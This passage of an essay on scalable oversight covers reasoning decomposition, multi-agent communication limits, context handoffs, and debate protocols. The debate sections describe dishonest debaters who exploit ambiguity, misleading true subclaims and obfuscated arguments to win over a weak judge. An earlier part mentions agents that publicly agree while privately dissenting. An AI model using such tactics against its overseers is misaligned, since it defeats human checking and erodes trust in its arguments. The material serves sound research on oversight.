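The definition of globality degree does not account for this search. With 12 roads in random order, the first one listed has a one-in-12 chance of being the road the driver needs. A clue that is right so rarely still meets the definition's low threshold, which helps explain why the road-following steps have a globality degree of only 3. To choose the right road every time, the model needs access to all 12.

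Checking the step is easier than writing it. A checker who sees "the driver is at D" and "D→F" can confirm that the driver reaches F without looking at the rest of the map, so an overseer can leave the search to the model. But this advantage disappears when a step claims that something is absent. "No other road leaves D" is short, but a checker has to read the entire list of roads to confirm it. The cycle task needs such a claim whenever the answer is no, because returning to A proves that B is out of reach only if no town along the way had a second road out.

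A step can also pass a local check even though the model missed a relevant premise, such as an exception to the legal rule it cites. The overseer then has to rely on the model's ability to find what matters.

Training on step-by-step reasoning can damage a model's ability to find facts in a long text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, studied hybrid models, in which most layers compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory and only a few can directly access any earlier token. They fine-tuned these models on chains of thought for mathematics problems, then tested whether the models could find a fact hidden in a long text.

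The table below shows the results for one of them, HypeNet-9B, at about 256,000 tokens. The last row shows the effect of a repair that restores some of the model's old weights.

| | Easiest search | Second search | Third search | MATH500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 17.6% |
| After fine-tuning on chains of thought | 100% | 9.4% | 22.8% | 39.8% |
| After the repair | 100% | 19.6% | 42.6% | 37.6% |

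The model more than doubled its score in mathematics but lost most of its ability to do the second search. An easy retrieval test would not have shown this loss. At 32,000 tokens the second search improved from 64.2% to 89.0%, so the loss was specific to long distances.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to the structure of the training text. Each part of a chain of thought depends mostly on what comes just before it, so training strengthens links between nearby tokens and does little for distant ones. They measured this training signal and found that it fell roughly exponentially with the distance between tokens. Ordinary instruction tuning didn't cause the same loss, and it raised the score on the second search from 67.2% to 78.4%. The repair restores the earlier weights that control which tokens the model attends to, but keeps what the model has learned about using the information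 in them.

The effect varied between models, and the largest had only 9 billion parameters. An ordinary transformer, in which every layer can attend to earlier text, may be much less vulnerable. Still, a developer who trains a model to write small, local steps should also test whether it can find a premise that appeared much earlier in the text.

### Weighing many weak clues

Many judgements depend on a large number of clues, none of them decisive. Suppose a company wants to know whether a particular employee wrote an anonymous letter. The letter misspells a word the way the employee does, mentions a meeting they attended, and has eight other features that fit them. No single feature would justify an accusation, but together they may be convincing.

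This case is easier than the cycle task because each clue is evidence by itself. If the clues are independent, a running tally of the odds can replace the clues already considered. For example, the odds might start even, with each clue 1.5 times as likely if the employee wrote the letter as if somebody else did. After three clues, the odds are 3.4 to 1 that the employee wrote it. The fourth clue multiplies them by 1.5, to 5.1 to 1, and after ten clues they are 58 to 1. Each step has only two premises, the odds so far and the weight of one clue, and the clues can be taken in any order.

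Schnabel and colleagues give a practical example with an even simpler tally. It is hard for a transformer to judge in one go whether most of a product's reviews are favourable, because the answer depends on all of them and information flow inside the model is limited. But a running count is enough, and for 1,000 reviews it takes about 10 bits.

The tally for the letter gives the wrong odds if the clues overlap. Suppose five of the ten features come from a template that the employee often uses. Those five should count as one clue, which makes the odds about 11 to 1 rather than 58 to 1. Someone who knows only the current odds can't make this correction, because the odds don't show which features have been counted. They would need a list of the clues so far, and the carried state would then grow with every new source.

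Later clues can also change the meaning of earlier ones. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, "brats" looked like evidence that the characters were teenagers until a reader learned that one of them had finished college. A tally that had already counted the word would have to undo that count. A tally is therefore safe only if, as a complete carried state must, it keeps everything that could matter when a new clue arrives.

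Even when the clues are independent, an overseer has to judge their weights. If each clue in the letter should have a weight of 1.3 instead of 1.5, the final odds are 14 to 1, about a quarter of the original figure. A checker looking at one step could easily find either weight reasonable. Measuring the weights on letters whose authors are known would help, but no such records exist for most everyday judgements.

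A model may also judge the letter as an experienced editor would, by recognising a familiar style, and then write a tally that supports its verdict. The overseer could test for this as in the pens problem, by correcting the misspelling and checking whether the model's odds fall by a factor of about 1.5, which is the factor the tally assigns to the misspelling.

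## What is lost when premises sit in different contexts

Suppose a country has 10,000 registered companies. One context lists the companies a bank has lent to, and another lists the companies under investigation for fraud. The bank wants to know whether any company is on both lists. A model with both lists in its context can check the companies one by one. If the lists stay in separate contexts, how much text has to pass between them?

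In the worst case, a summary of the loan list must be about as long as the list itself to guarantee a right answer. Each of the 10,000 companies is either on the loan list or not, so there are 2^10,000 possible loan lists. There are fewer possible summaries shorter than 10,000 bits, so two different loan lists must produce the same summary. Some company, say Acme, is on only one of those two lists. If Acme is the only company under investigation, the right answer is yes for one loan list and no for the other. The model with the investigation list receives the same summary either way, so it gets one of them wrong.

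Sending messages in both directions doesn't help much. This problem, called set disjointness, is a standard example in communication complexity, the study of how much separate parties must tell each other. Computer scientists have proved that the number of bits the parties must exchange grows in proportion to the number of possible items, even if they send as many messages as they like and accept a small chance of error. For a million companies, an answer that is always right could take 59,000 tokens, even if each token carried the full 17 bits. Short lists are easier. If the bank has lent to only 20 companies, one context can send the 20 names.

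A "yes" is also easy to check, because one context can send "Acme" and the other can look for it, but a "no" has no short proof. For any loan list A, the investigation list of all companies not on A doesn't overlap with it, so there must be a note that both contexts accept as proof of a "no". Suppose the same note also works for a different loan list B and the companies not on B. Each context checks the note only against its own list, so both would also accept it if one held A and the other held the companies not on B, or if one held B and the other held the companies not on A. Since A and B differ, at least one of those mixed pairs overlaps, and the contexts would accept a false "no". So every loan list needs its own note, and some notes must be about 10,000 bits long.

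Splitting the lists by first letter avoids the problem. One context could hold the companies from both lists whose names begin with A, another those that begin with B, and so on. The model then answers yes or no in each context, and these 26 short replies are enough to answer the question. The problem comes from separating premises that a model has to compare. Globality degree, a count of how many tokens matter together, doesn't measure this separation.

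### Three tasks with different costs

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) work out the overhead of splitting a task among agents, each a model working in its own context, for three common kinds of task. The N input items are divided equally among w agents, which send each other one token at a time.

Recall is the task that can be split among agents with the least overhead. For example, suppose three agents each hold two entries from a phone book, and all know which name to look up. Each agent searches its own entries, and the one that finds the name sends the number to a manager. More agents can search a larger phone book without taking longer or sending more messages.

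State tracking means following something that can change with every item, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Suppose four agents each get two symbols of the string 11100100. In order, they find an even, odd, odd and even number of 1s. The second agent combines the first two results, the fourth combines the last two, and both get odd. The fourth agent then combines those results and gets even. With 1,024 symbols and 32 agents, each agent works through 32 symbols, and combining the results takes five rounds. The total is about 37 stages instead of 1,024, but nearly every agent has to send a message.

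In k-hop reasoning, the agents hold different links of a chain. Suppose the question is "Who is the friend of Bob's boss?" One agent has the fact that Ann is Bob's boss, and another has the fact that Carl is Ann's friend. The manager has to ask for Bob's boss, wait for "Ann", and then ask for Ann's friend. As in the Mountain King question, extra agents don't shorten the wait.

The table shows how the costs grow, leaving out constant factors.

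| Task | Time | Messages | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | constant | constant | w |
| State tracking | N/w + log w | w | N |
| k-hop reasoning | k | k | w × k |

For k-hop reasoning, the table gives the worst case, in which the links are scattered across agents. If one agent holds all of them, it can follow the chain without communicating with the others.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove two general limits. Splitting a task among agents never reduces total computation by more than a constant factor, because one agent could imitate all the others in turn. And if a fixed number of messages is enough for inputs of any length, a single agent could solve the task in a fixed number of steps, so splitting can save time only on tasks where the number of messages grows with the input. These proofs use the same simplified transformer that Amiri and colleagues studied, and they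 assume that one agent could fit the whole input into its context.

The messages in k-hop reasoning slow it down but may help an overseer. In the Mountain King question, a model could go from the composer to Oslo without writing "Norway". If one context held the composer's nationality and another held the list of capitals, the first would have to send "Norway" to the second, and an overseer could read it. This works only for facts that the model doesn't remember.

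Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these methods on two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fixed in advance what each model would send and where, so the models only had to follow the plan. For comparison, several copies of the model each read the whole input and voted on the answer.

Voting got worse at finding a fact in a document as the document got longer, while agents that were each given one section did equally well at every length. Agents that combined their results in rounds also did better than voting at telling whether a string had an odd or even number of 1s, especially for long strings. As the theory predicts, sending more messages shortened the wait, up to a point. With very many agents, the wait grew slightly because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure.

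For k-hop questions, asking for one link at a time usually worked better than voting, and its advantage grew with the number of hops. Voting sometimes did better at four hops, the fewest tested. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that each round of messages adds a chance of failure, which can outweigh the benefit of searching a smaller set of facts.

### Long contexts against handoffs

Splitting a task can therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put both kinds into one formula. A model makes more mistakes as its context fills up. Restarting from a summary clears the context, but the summary may leave out something later steps need.

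Their example is an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. A step with c tokens in its context has a cost of

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005 × c

and succeeds with probability e^(−g). Costs are convenient because they add up. If the total cost of a task is G, the chance that every step succeeds is e^(−G). The first transaction fails about 0.9% of the time and the twentieth about 4.6%.

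If one agent handles 20 transactions, the contexts of its 20 steps add up to 104,000 tokens. The total cost is

20 × 0.002 + 0.000005 × 104,000 = 0.56

which gives a 57% chance of getting the whole ledger right.

Now suppose a fresh agent takes over after every five transactions, starting from a 300-token summary. The first agent has no summary to read, and its five steps cost 0.065. Each of the other three pays 0.0725, slightly more because the summary takes up space, plus 0.02 for whatever the summary lost. The total is

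0.065 + 3 × (0.0725 + 0.02) = 0.3425

so the chance of success rises to 71%. This ignores the tokens spent on writing the summaries, which would leave each agent a little less room to think.

The same formula gives the chance of success for other ways of dividing the work:

| Transactions per agent | Ledger of 20 | Ledger of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 5% |
| 5 | 71% | 16% |
| 10 | 67% | 12% |
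| All of them | 57% | 0.002% |

Handing over after every transaction is slightly worse than using one agent for 20 transactions, because 19 handoffs cost more than the shorter contexts save. For long ledgers, the best number of steps per agent is about

√(2h / (λ × k))

where h is the cost of a handoff, λ is the extra cost per token of context, and k is the number of tokens that each step adds. Here that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5.

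If a longer context caused no extra mistakes, λ would be zero and splitting could never help. The smallest possible steps would be best if no information were lost between steps. MAKER comes close to this because the state it passes to each step is complete.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen chose the numbers in that example for illustration. They then ran gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on real ledgers. Some transactions reverse an earlier payment or release money that an earlier transaction set aside. These refer to the earlier transaction only by its number, so the model has to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note.

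When one agent did the whole ledger, it got 2.7% of steps wrong with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context and 71% wrong with more than 36,000. A limit on how much the model could write per step explains some of this rise, but most of it remained when steps that hit the limit were excluded.

To measure what is lost in a handoff, Anchan and Sen let an agent process 12 transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Agents working from notes made fewer mistakes, 2.0% against 5.2%, because their contexts were shorter. After correcting for context length, Anchan and Sen estimated the loss from the handoff at 0.036, but this is very uncertain, with a range from below zero to 0.18.

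They predicted from these measurements that agents with five transactions each would start to beat a single agent at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. They then compared the two systems on 100 ledgers each of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. The table shows how often a system got every transaction right and passed on every balance correctly. It leaves out percentage fees, because a fee calculated from a wrong balance is wrong even if the arithmetic is right.

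| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five each, predicted | Five each, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The five-step agents won at all three lengths, and also when Anchan and Sen counted only whether the final balance was right. The predictions were off by at most nine percentage points. But all three lengths are beyond the predicted crossover, so the experiment doesn't show where the lead changes. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of the analysis after the runs finished, which makes the close match a little less impressive.

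The comparison wasn't perfectly equal either. On ledgers of 20 transactions, the five-step agents wrote about twice as much text as the single agent, mostly in their notes. At 100 transactions, the two systems wrote about the same amount, but the single agent read ten times as much because it reread its growing context at every step.

The experiment's design also favored handoffs. Each note had to list the balance, all money still set aside and the last 12 transactions, and no transaction referred back more than 12 steps. The researchers knew in advance what later steps would need and could require each note to include it. In most real projects, nobody knows which early detail will matter later, and a note of the same length could easily omit it.

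How fast errors grow also depends on the task. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems for the same model. It got 5.5% of the problems wrong with almost no extra text and 6.0% wrong with 63,000 tokens in the context. But in the long context it failed to give the answer in the requested format in 25.5% of cases, up from none in the short context. Repeating the format instruction at the end might fix that without splitting the task.

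### Whether one agent is enough

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should be the default. Let C be everything one agent can see, M a message written from it, and Y the right answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is again mutual information. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. Someone with the full context could always write the message themselves and use only that, so they can't do worse than someone who only gets the message.

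They tested this on multi-hop questions, giving every system the same total number of reasoning tokens. In the design most like a single agent, a planner divided the question into ordered steps, one agent after another worked on them, and a last agent wrote the answer. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent got 41.8% of questions right on average, and the agents in sequence got 37.9%. With ten times as many tokens, both scores rose by only 0.8 points, and a debate between two agents nearly matched the single agent, with 42.0%.

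With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the agents in sequence got wrong. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the agents' reasoning but not in the final answer.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context, as Tran and Kiela point out. When they replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the agents in sequence did better than the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the gap narrowed but the single agent stayed ahead. Their questions were short and drew on facts that the models had learned in training, so no premise started out in a separate context. The argument still applies to the bank's two lists, but it implies only that putting them together would be at least as good as sending summaries, which helps only if both lists fit into one context.

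In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that how well the work is split among agents matters a great deal. They tested six systems that automatically design a team of agents. On most tasks, taking the most common of five answers from a single model worked better than these systems, often for less than a tenth of the cost.

The researchers built a task to suit the teams. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a record of what several investors bought and sold. The question is which investor reaches a certain profit or loss first or last. Most of the work for one investor doesn't depend on the others. GPT-5 scored 57.0% when it answered five times and took a vote, and the best automatic system added six points for almost twice the cost.

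The researchers then designed a team of agents themselves. One agent works out what the problem requires. For each investor, another agent finds the relevant prices in the tables and passes them to a third, which does the calculations. An ordinary program assigns the work and compares the results. With this design, GPT-5 scored 96.5% and cost about as much as voting.

Many of the automatic systems use several agents but hardly split the work, so no agent gets a smaller problem. In one of them, GPT-5's agents agreed unanimously from the start in over 90% of cases. Another system produced 14 final designs, half of which just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

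Anchan and Sen think both sides are right about different tasks. On short questions, one agent's context never gets long enough to cause much trouble, so handoffs only do harm. With long price tables, shorter contexts can prevent more errors than the handoffs cause. That seems broadly right, but the program in the expert design also took over the final comparison, so shorter contexts may not explain the whole gain of 39.5 points. A good split also doesn't help if the model is too weak. GPT-4o stayed at about 22% with the same design because it kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes.

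Newer models may be better at designing their own teams than GPT-5, which came out in 2025. But the experiment still shows how much can depend on a decision made before any of the steps an overseer would check.

### When the pieces depend on each other

The share price task splits naturally into nearly independent pieces. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared tasks whose pieces vary in how independent they are. They cut inputs of 128,000 tokens into chunks, gave each chunk to a separate agent and had a manager combine the replies. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on three of their tasks. In the first, the model looks up a value in a long list. In the second, it finds, for example, the fifth-smallest number. In the third, it reads a script in which one character's name is hidden and has to work out who the character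 is.

| Chunk size in tokens | Looking up a value | Finding a number by rank | Identifying a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 47% | 4% |
| 4,000 | 99% | 50% | 5% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 57% | 7% |
| 64,000 | 91% | 39% | 17% |
| Not split | 15% | 9% | 18% |

With splitting, the model went from usually failing the lookup task to almost always getting it right. On the character task, smaller chunks made the model less accurate, because identifying a character means noticing how other people talk to them in different scenes, and no single chunk contains enough of those scenes. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens didn't help, probably because the relevant scenes can be much further apart. The character results are weaker evidence than the lookup results, since character scores were low even without splitting and the effect was smaller for GPT-4o mini.

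Xu and colleagues divide the errors by cause: dependence between chunks, long contexts, and mistakes in combining the replies. If dependence between chunks is the main problem, a better model for each chunk won't solve it, because the necessary information never reaches the manager.

Sometimes the solution is to change the question the agents are asked. Suppose one chunk contains the numbers 3, 8 and 9, another contains 5, 6 and 7, and the question asks for the second-smallest number. If each agent answers that question about its own chunk, the manager gets 8 and 6, but the right answer is 5. If each agent instead returns its two smallest numbers, the manager gets 3, 8, 5 and 6 and can find the answer. In the study, a planning model rewrote the agents' instructions in this way, which worked better than repeating the question to each agent.

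Two numbers from each chunk are always enough to answer this question, but finding the hundredth-smallest number might require each agent to return a hundred. Nobody has found a similar rule for the character task, where a remark in one scene may matter only because of something in another.

### What agents fail to tell each other

A message can also leave out the evidence and keep only an opinion about it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a customer who ordered a cable with one of two connector types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Alone, each agent can only say that there is a 50% chance of a match. Both probabilities are correct, but the agents learn nothing by exchanging them. They can tell whether the right cable arrived if they exchange the connector types instead.

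Probabilities are enough in other cases. Suppose each agent reads a different sensor that reports on whether a machine is faulty, and the sensors' errors are independent. A manager can then combine the agents' estimates without seeing the readings, as in the running tally for the anonymous letter. Evidence that the agents share, such as an inspection report, should again count only once.

Chu and Shen tested both cases with small open-weight models. With independent sensors, combining the probabilities correctly gave the best possible estimate. In a harder version of the connector task, which also involved capacity and temperature, combining probabilities gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the product details gave it in all 60. The details are also easier for an overseer to check, because a local check can confirm that two connector types match but can't determine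 this from two reports of 50%.

Agents that send facts may still not know which ones to send. Suppose one agent has a manual with 1,024 error codes, each marked "repair" or "replace", and another knows which code a machine is showing. If the agent with the manual has to write first, it needs to send all 1,024 entries, at one bit each. If the other agent asks first, its question takes 10 bits and the reply takes one. This is the two-list problem with a single item on the second list.

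With a limit of 64 tokens and manuals of 16 and 64 entries, the models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the code asked first. When the manual had to come first, the entries didn't always fit, and the models answered only 74 correctly. A compact encoding of the whole manual removed the difference at these sizes.

With 1,024 entries, the whole manual fitted into 256 tokens of the compact code, but the model that received it got only 22 of 25 answers right. The model had all the information but failed to decode it correctly, and it got all 25 right when it had more room to reason. So a short message can shift work into the reader's reasoning, which may be unwritten or hard to follow, and a person checking the message would have to decode it too.

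Asking first also works only if the agent does ask. Gemma 4 E4B, another small model, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and answered 35 questions correctly, slightly fewer than when the manual came first.

People have similar trouble. Suppose three interviewers are choosing between two candidates, Ben and Mia. All three know the same two good things about Ben, and each knows a different good thing about Mia. If each counts only what they know, they all prefer Ben by two to one. If they pool what they know, Mia wins by three to two. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), a review of 65 studies found that groups talk much more about what everyone already knows. They were also far less likely to choose correctly than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

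HiddenBench tests language models in this situation. In each of its 65 tasks, according to *Consilience* (2026), every agent gets the shared facts and a private clue, and the agents discuss the problem before they decide. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) reports that groups did much worse than a single agent with all the clues. It also cites Silo-Bench, a test in which agents sometimes exchanged enough information but still didn't combine it into the right answer.

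Agents may also hold back their doubts. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes a test for this. In each round, every agent privately writes down its real opinion, publishes an answer to the group, and chooses whether to share one of its own documents. Researchers can then see when an agent publicly agrees with the others but privately thinks they are wrong, which the record of an ordinary discussion would not show.

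Some of these failures start with the agent that assigns the work. *PerspectiveGap* therefore tests whether a model gives each member of its team the right information. An overseer can check this by reading the instructions before the agents start.

Missing facts are harder to find afterwards. If an interviewer never mentions Mia's strength, every sentence in the discussion may be true, and the choice of Ben follows from what the group discussed, so a local check would pass it. To find the mistake, an overseer has to compare the discussion with what each interviewer knew. Chu and Shen could do something similar because they wrote the cases and knew which facts would settle them. In real work, an overseer may have a full log of every context but no list of the facts that matter, and may have to read all the logs together to notice what is missing.

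## Decomposed arguments whose flaw cannot be located

An overseer with more logs than anyone can read could ask a second model to find mistakes in them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a game between two models, usually called Alice and Bob. Alice answers a question and Bob disputes her answer. In the recursive version, Alice supports her answer with subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, and Alice supports that one with smaller subclaims. They continue until the disputed claim is small enough for a judge to check, and whoever is right about it wins.

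### Why a weak judge might be enough

The 2018 paper gives the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She splits this into two claims, that there are 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The judge can confirm that 15 + 11 = 26, but since the true total is 25, at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. Bob disputes the second. Each round halves the range, so after at most seven rounds Alice has to claim that a particular number, such as 91, is prime. The judge then only has to see that 91 = 7 × 13. For a million numbers, 20 rounds would be enough.

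Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with modest abilities settle any question in PSPACE, which is roughly the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that if a circuit of s simple operations can compute the answer, the judge needs to see at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits.

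But perfect play means that Bob always finds a false subclaim, however much computation that takes.

### Arguments that neither side can fault

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the game by arguing about physics problems. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they couldn't work out the answers themselves.

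Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules in response. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Under a new rule, the opponent could question a teammate of the debater who had seen the debate only up to that statement. Others made subclaims that were all true but had a misleading implication. The honest side could then dispute whether the subclaims supported the answer.

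The researchers found no rule to deal with one other tactic, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument from many plausible subclaims, a few of them false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only reply that each step has a small chance of being false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they believed they could construct one for every physics question they had studied.

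Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but to tell which, he would need information about the factors that nobody can work out.

A judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. This was harder in the physics debates, because honest arguments were also long and depended on every step.

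In formal logic, there is a recipe for defending any false claim F this way. Alice picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, there are two possibilities:

| | "A" | "If A, then F" |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | True | False |
| A is false | False | True |

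Exactly one of the two subclaims is false, and nobody knows which. Alice can defend each of them in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. She doesn't know which one it is either, so reading her private reasoning wouldn't help find it.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims that must all be true, and Bob is 99% confident in each. That is a reasonable level of confidence for most claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

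0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Subclaims that are each 99% likely to be true are compatible with very different conclusions about the whole argument. If the subclaims are either all true or all false, the argument holds 99% of the time. If exactly one is false and it could be any of them, the argument never holds. Judging each subclaim separately can't distinguish these cases.

Even if the errors are independent, a judge who wants to be 90% sure of the conclusion must be about 99.9% sure of each subclaim. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in the final claims to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought that level of confidence was probably unreasonable.

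Checking a few subclaims at random rarely helps. If one of an argument's 100 subclaims is false, a single check has a 1% chance of finding it, and a judge would have to check 50 different subclaims to have an even chance. Passed checks are also weak evidence that the argument is sound. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one such flaw, finding no error in ten random subclaims lowers the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 47%.

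Recursion makes this worse. With three levels of 100 subclaims each, if Bob guesses at each level, he will reach a single false claim at the bottom once in a million debates. Alice wins all the others, so training on the results would reward her for obfuscating.

A verifier that reads every step could find the flaw if somebody wrote out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why writing it out may be impossible. A computation that is short for an AI system can become far too long to produce once each step has to be simple enough for a person to judge. Debate was meant to avoid writing out the whole argument by following a single path through it.

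Giving subquestions to isolated contexts has a similar weakness. According to Barnes, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in this setup is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. An overseer can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without unpacking the whole tree of subquestions.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way around the problem in 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) revises it. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

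1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability p that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities. A rule agreed in advance, such as "yes if all are true", turns the combination into a result of 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice scores the result minus p if she said "too low", p minus the result if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right".
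5. Alice picks a subclaim to continue with. Bob's probability for it becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human verdict on the remaining claim replaces the random result.

Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's, and later rounds count for more. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw using Bob's first probability matches her answer.

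Suppose Alice defends a false answer with 100 subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob is sure the answer is wrong, so he sets p = 0. If he then gave each subclaim 99% and treated the errors as independent, the draw would come out "yes" 37% of the time. Alice could say p was too low and gain 0.37 on average.

Bob can avoid this by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Every draw then gives "no", which matches p = 0. Alice has to pick a subclaim, and Bob's probability for it is 99%. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she scores

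0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice also scores zero on average if she says "too high". To do better, she would need to know which subclaim is false, and she would then score by exposing the flaw in her own argument. If she can identify the false subclaim, a Bob with similar abilities can too, and he would already have given it a low probability.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it has bugs without finding any. In the new protocol that suspicion is enough for Bob, and Alice must write code with enough tests to make it trustworthy.

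### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two halves, one for an honest Alice and one for a dishonest Alice. Both depend on the number of rounds, d, and on ρ, which limits how sensitive her argument may be to errors in the subclaims.

- If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable enough, she can score at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by being honest, whatever Bob does.
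- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average score to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice scores at least 1/256. If she answers only 60% of questions correctly, she scores at most 60% of that, plus η. Alice therefore scores highest by being honest, as long as η is much smaller than 1/256. This holds on average, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong.

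Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 1/η² and 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. 2³ᑫ is 4,096 for four subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁹⁰ for 100, so the general construction is practical only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts. The proof also builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the right answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training will find one.

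### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if the probability that each subclaim is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρ × ε, even if the errors coincide in the worst possible way. The 2025 preprint used a different definition, which led to an error in its main theorem. The 2026 version corrects the error.

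Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of wrong studies is 0.66. The chance that 17 or more are wrong can't exceed 0.66/17, or about 4%, because otherwise the average would be higher than 0.66. So ρ is about 4, and the argument is stable.

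If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study can overturn the majority. With a 1% chance of error in each, the conclusion could be wrong up to 50% of the time, so ρ is 50. For an argument with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100. Most of the chains of reasoning in earlier sections are like this, including the pens problem, where every sum has to be right. Grouping the steps in pairs doesn't lower ρ. Each pair has a ρ of 2, but 128 steps need seven levels of pairs, so ρ for the whole argument is still 2⁷ = 128.

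If an argument is less stable than the rules allow, Bob can defeat it even when it is correct, by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions, but a dishonest Alice still gains nothing, because the second half of the theorem doesn't require stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend these rejections by arguing that people should distrust any argument that depends precisely on many rough judgements. For mathematics, they suggest having the debaters write machine-checked proofs instead.

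Barnes praised the technical work but replied that it should not change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, it was always possible to stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She doesn't think the protocol solves her original examples, because its stability condition excludes proofs and any other argument in which errors accumulate. But she conceded that her debaters might have found more stable arguments if they had used more independent lines of evidence.

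I think Barnes is right about arguments made of essential steps. How much this matters depends on how many important questions also have a stable argument, and nobody knows how many do. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for the claims at the bottom of the argument. But a judge would have to tell whether the evidence is independent. In the anonymous letter case, five clues that seemed separate all came from one template.

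### When random checks work

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity is above the limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

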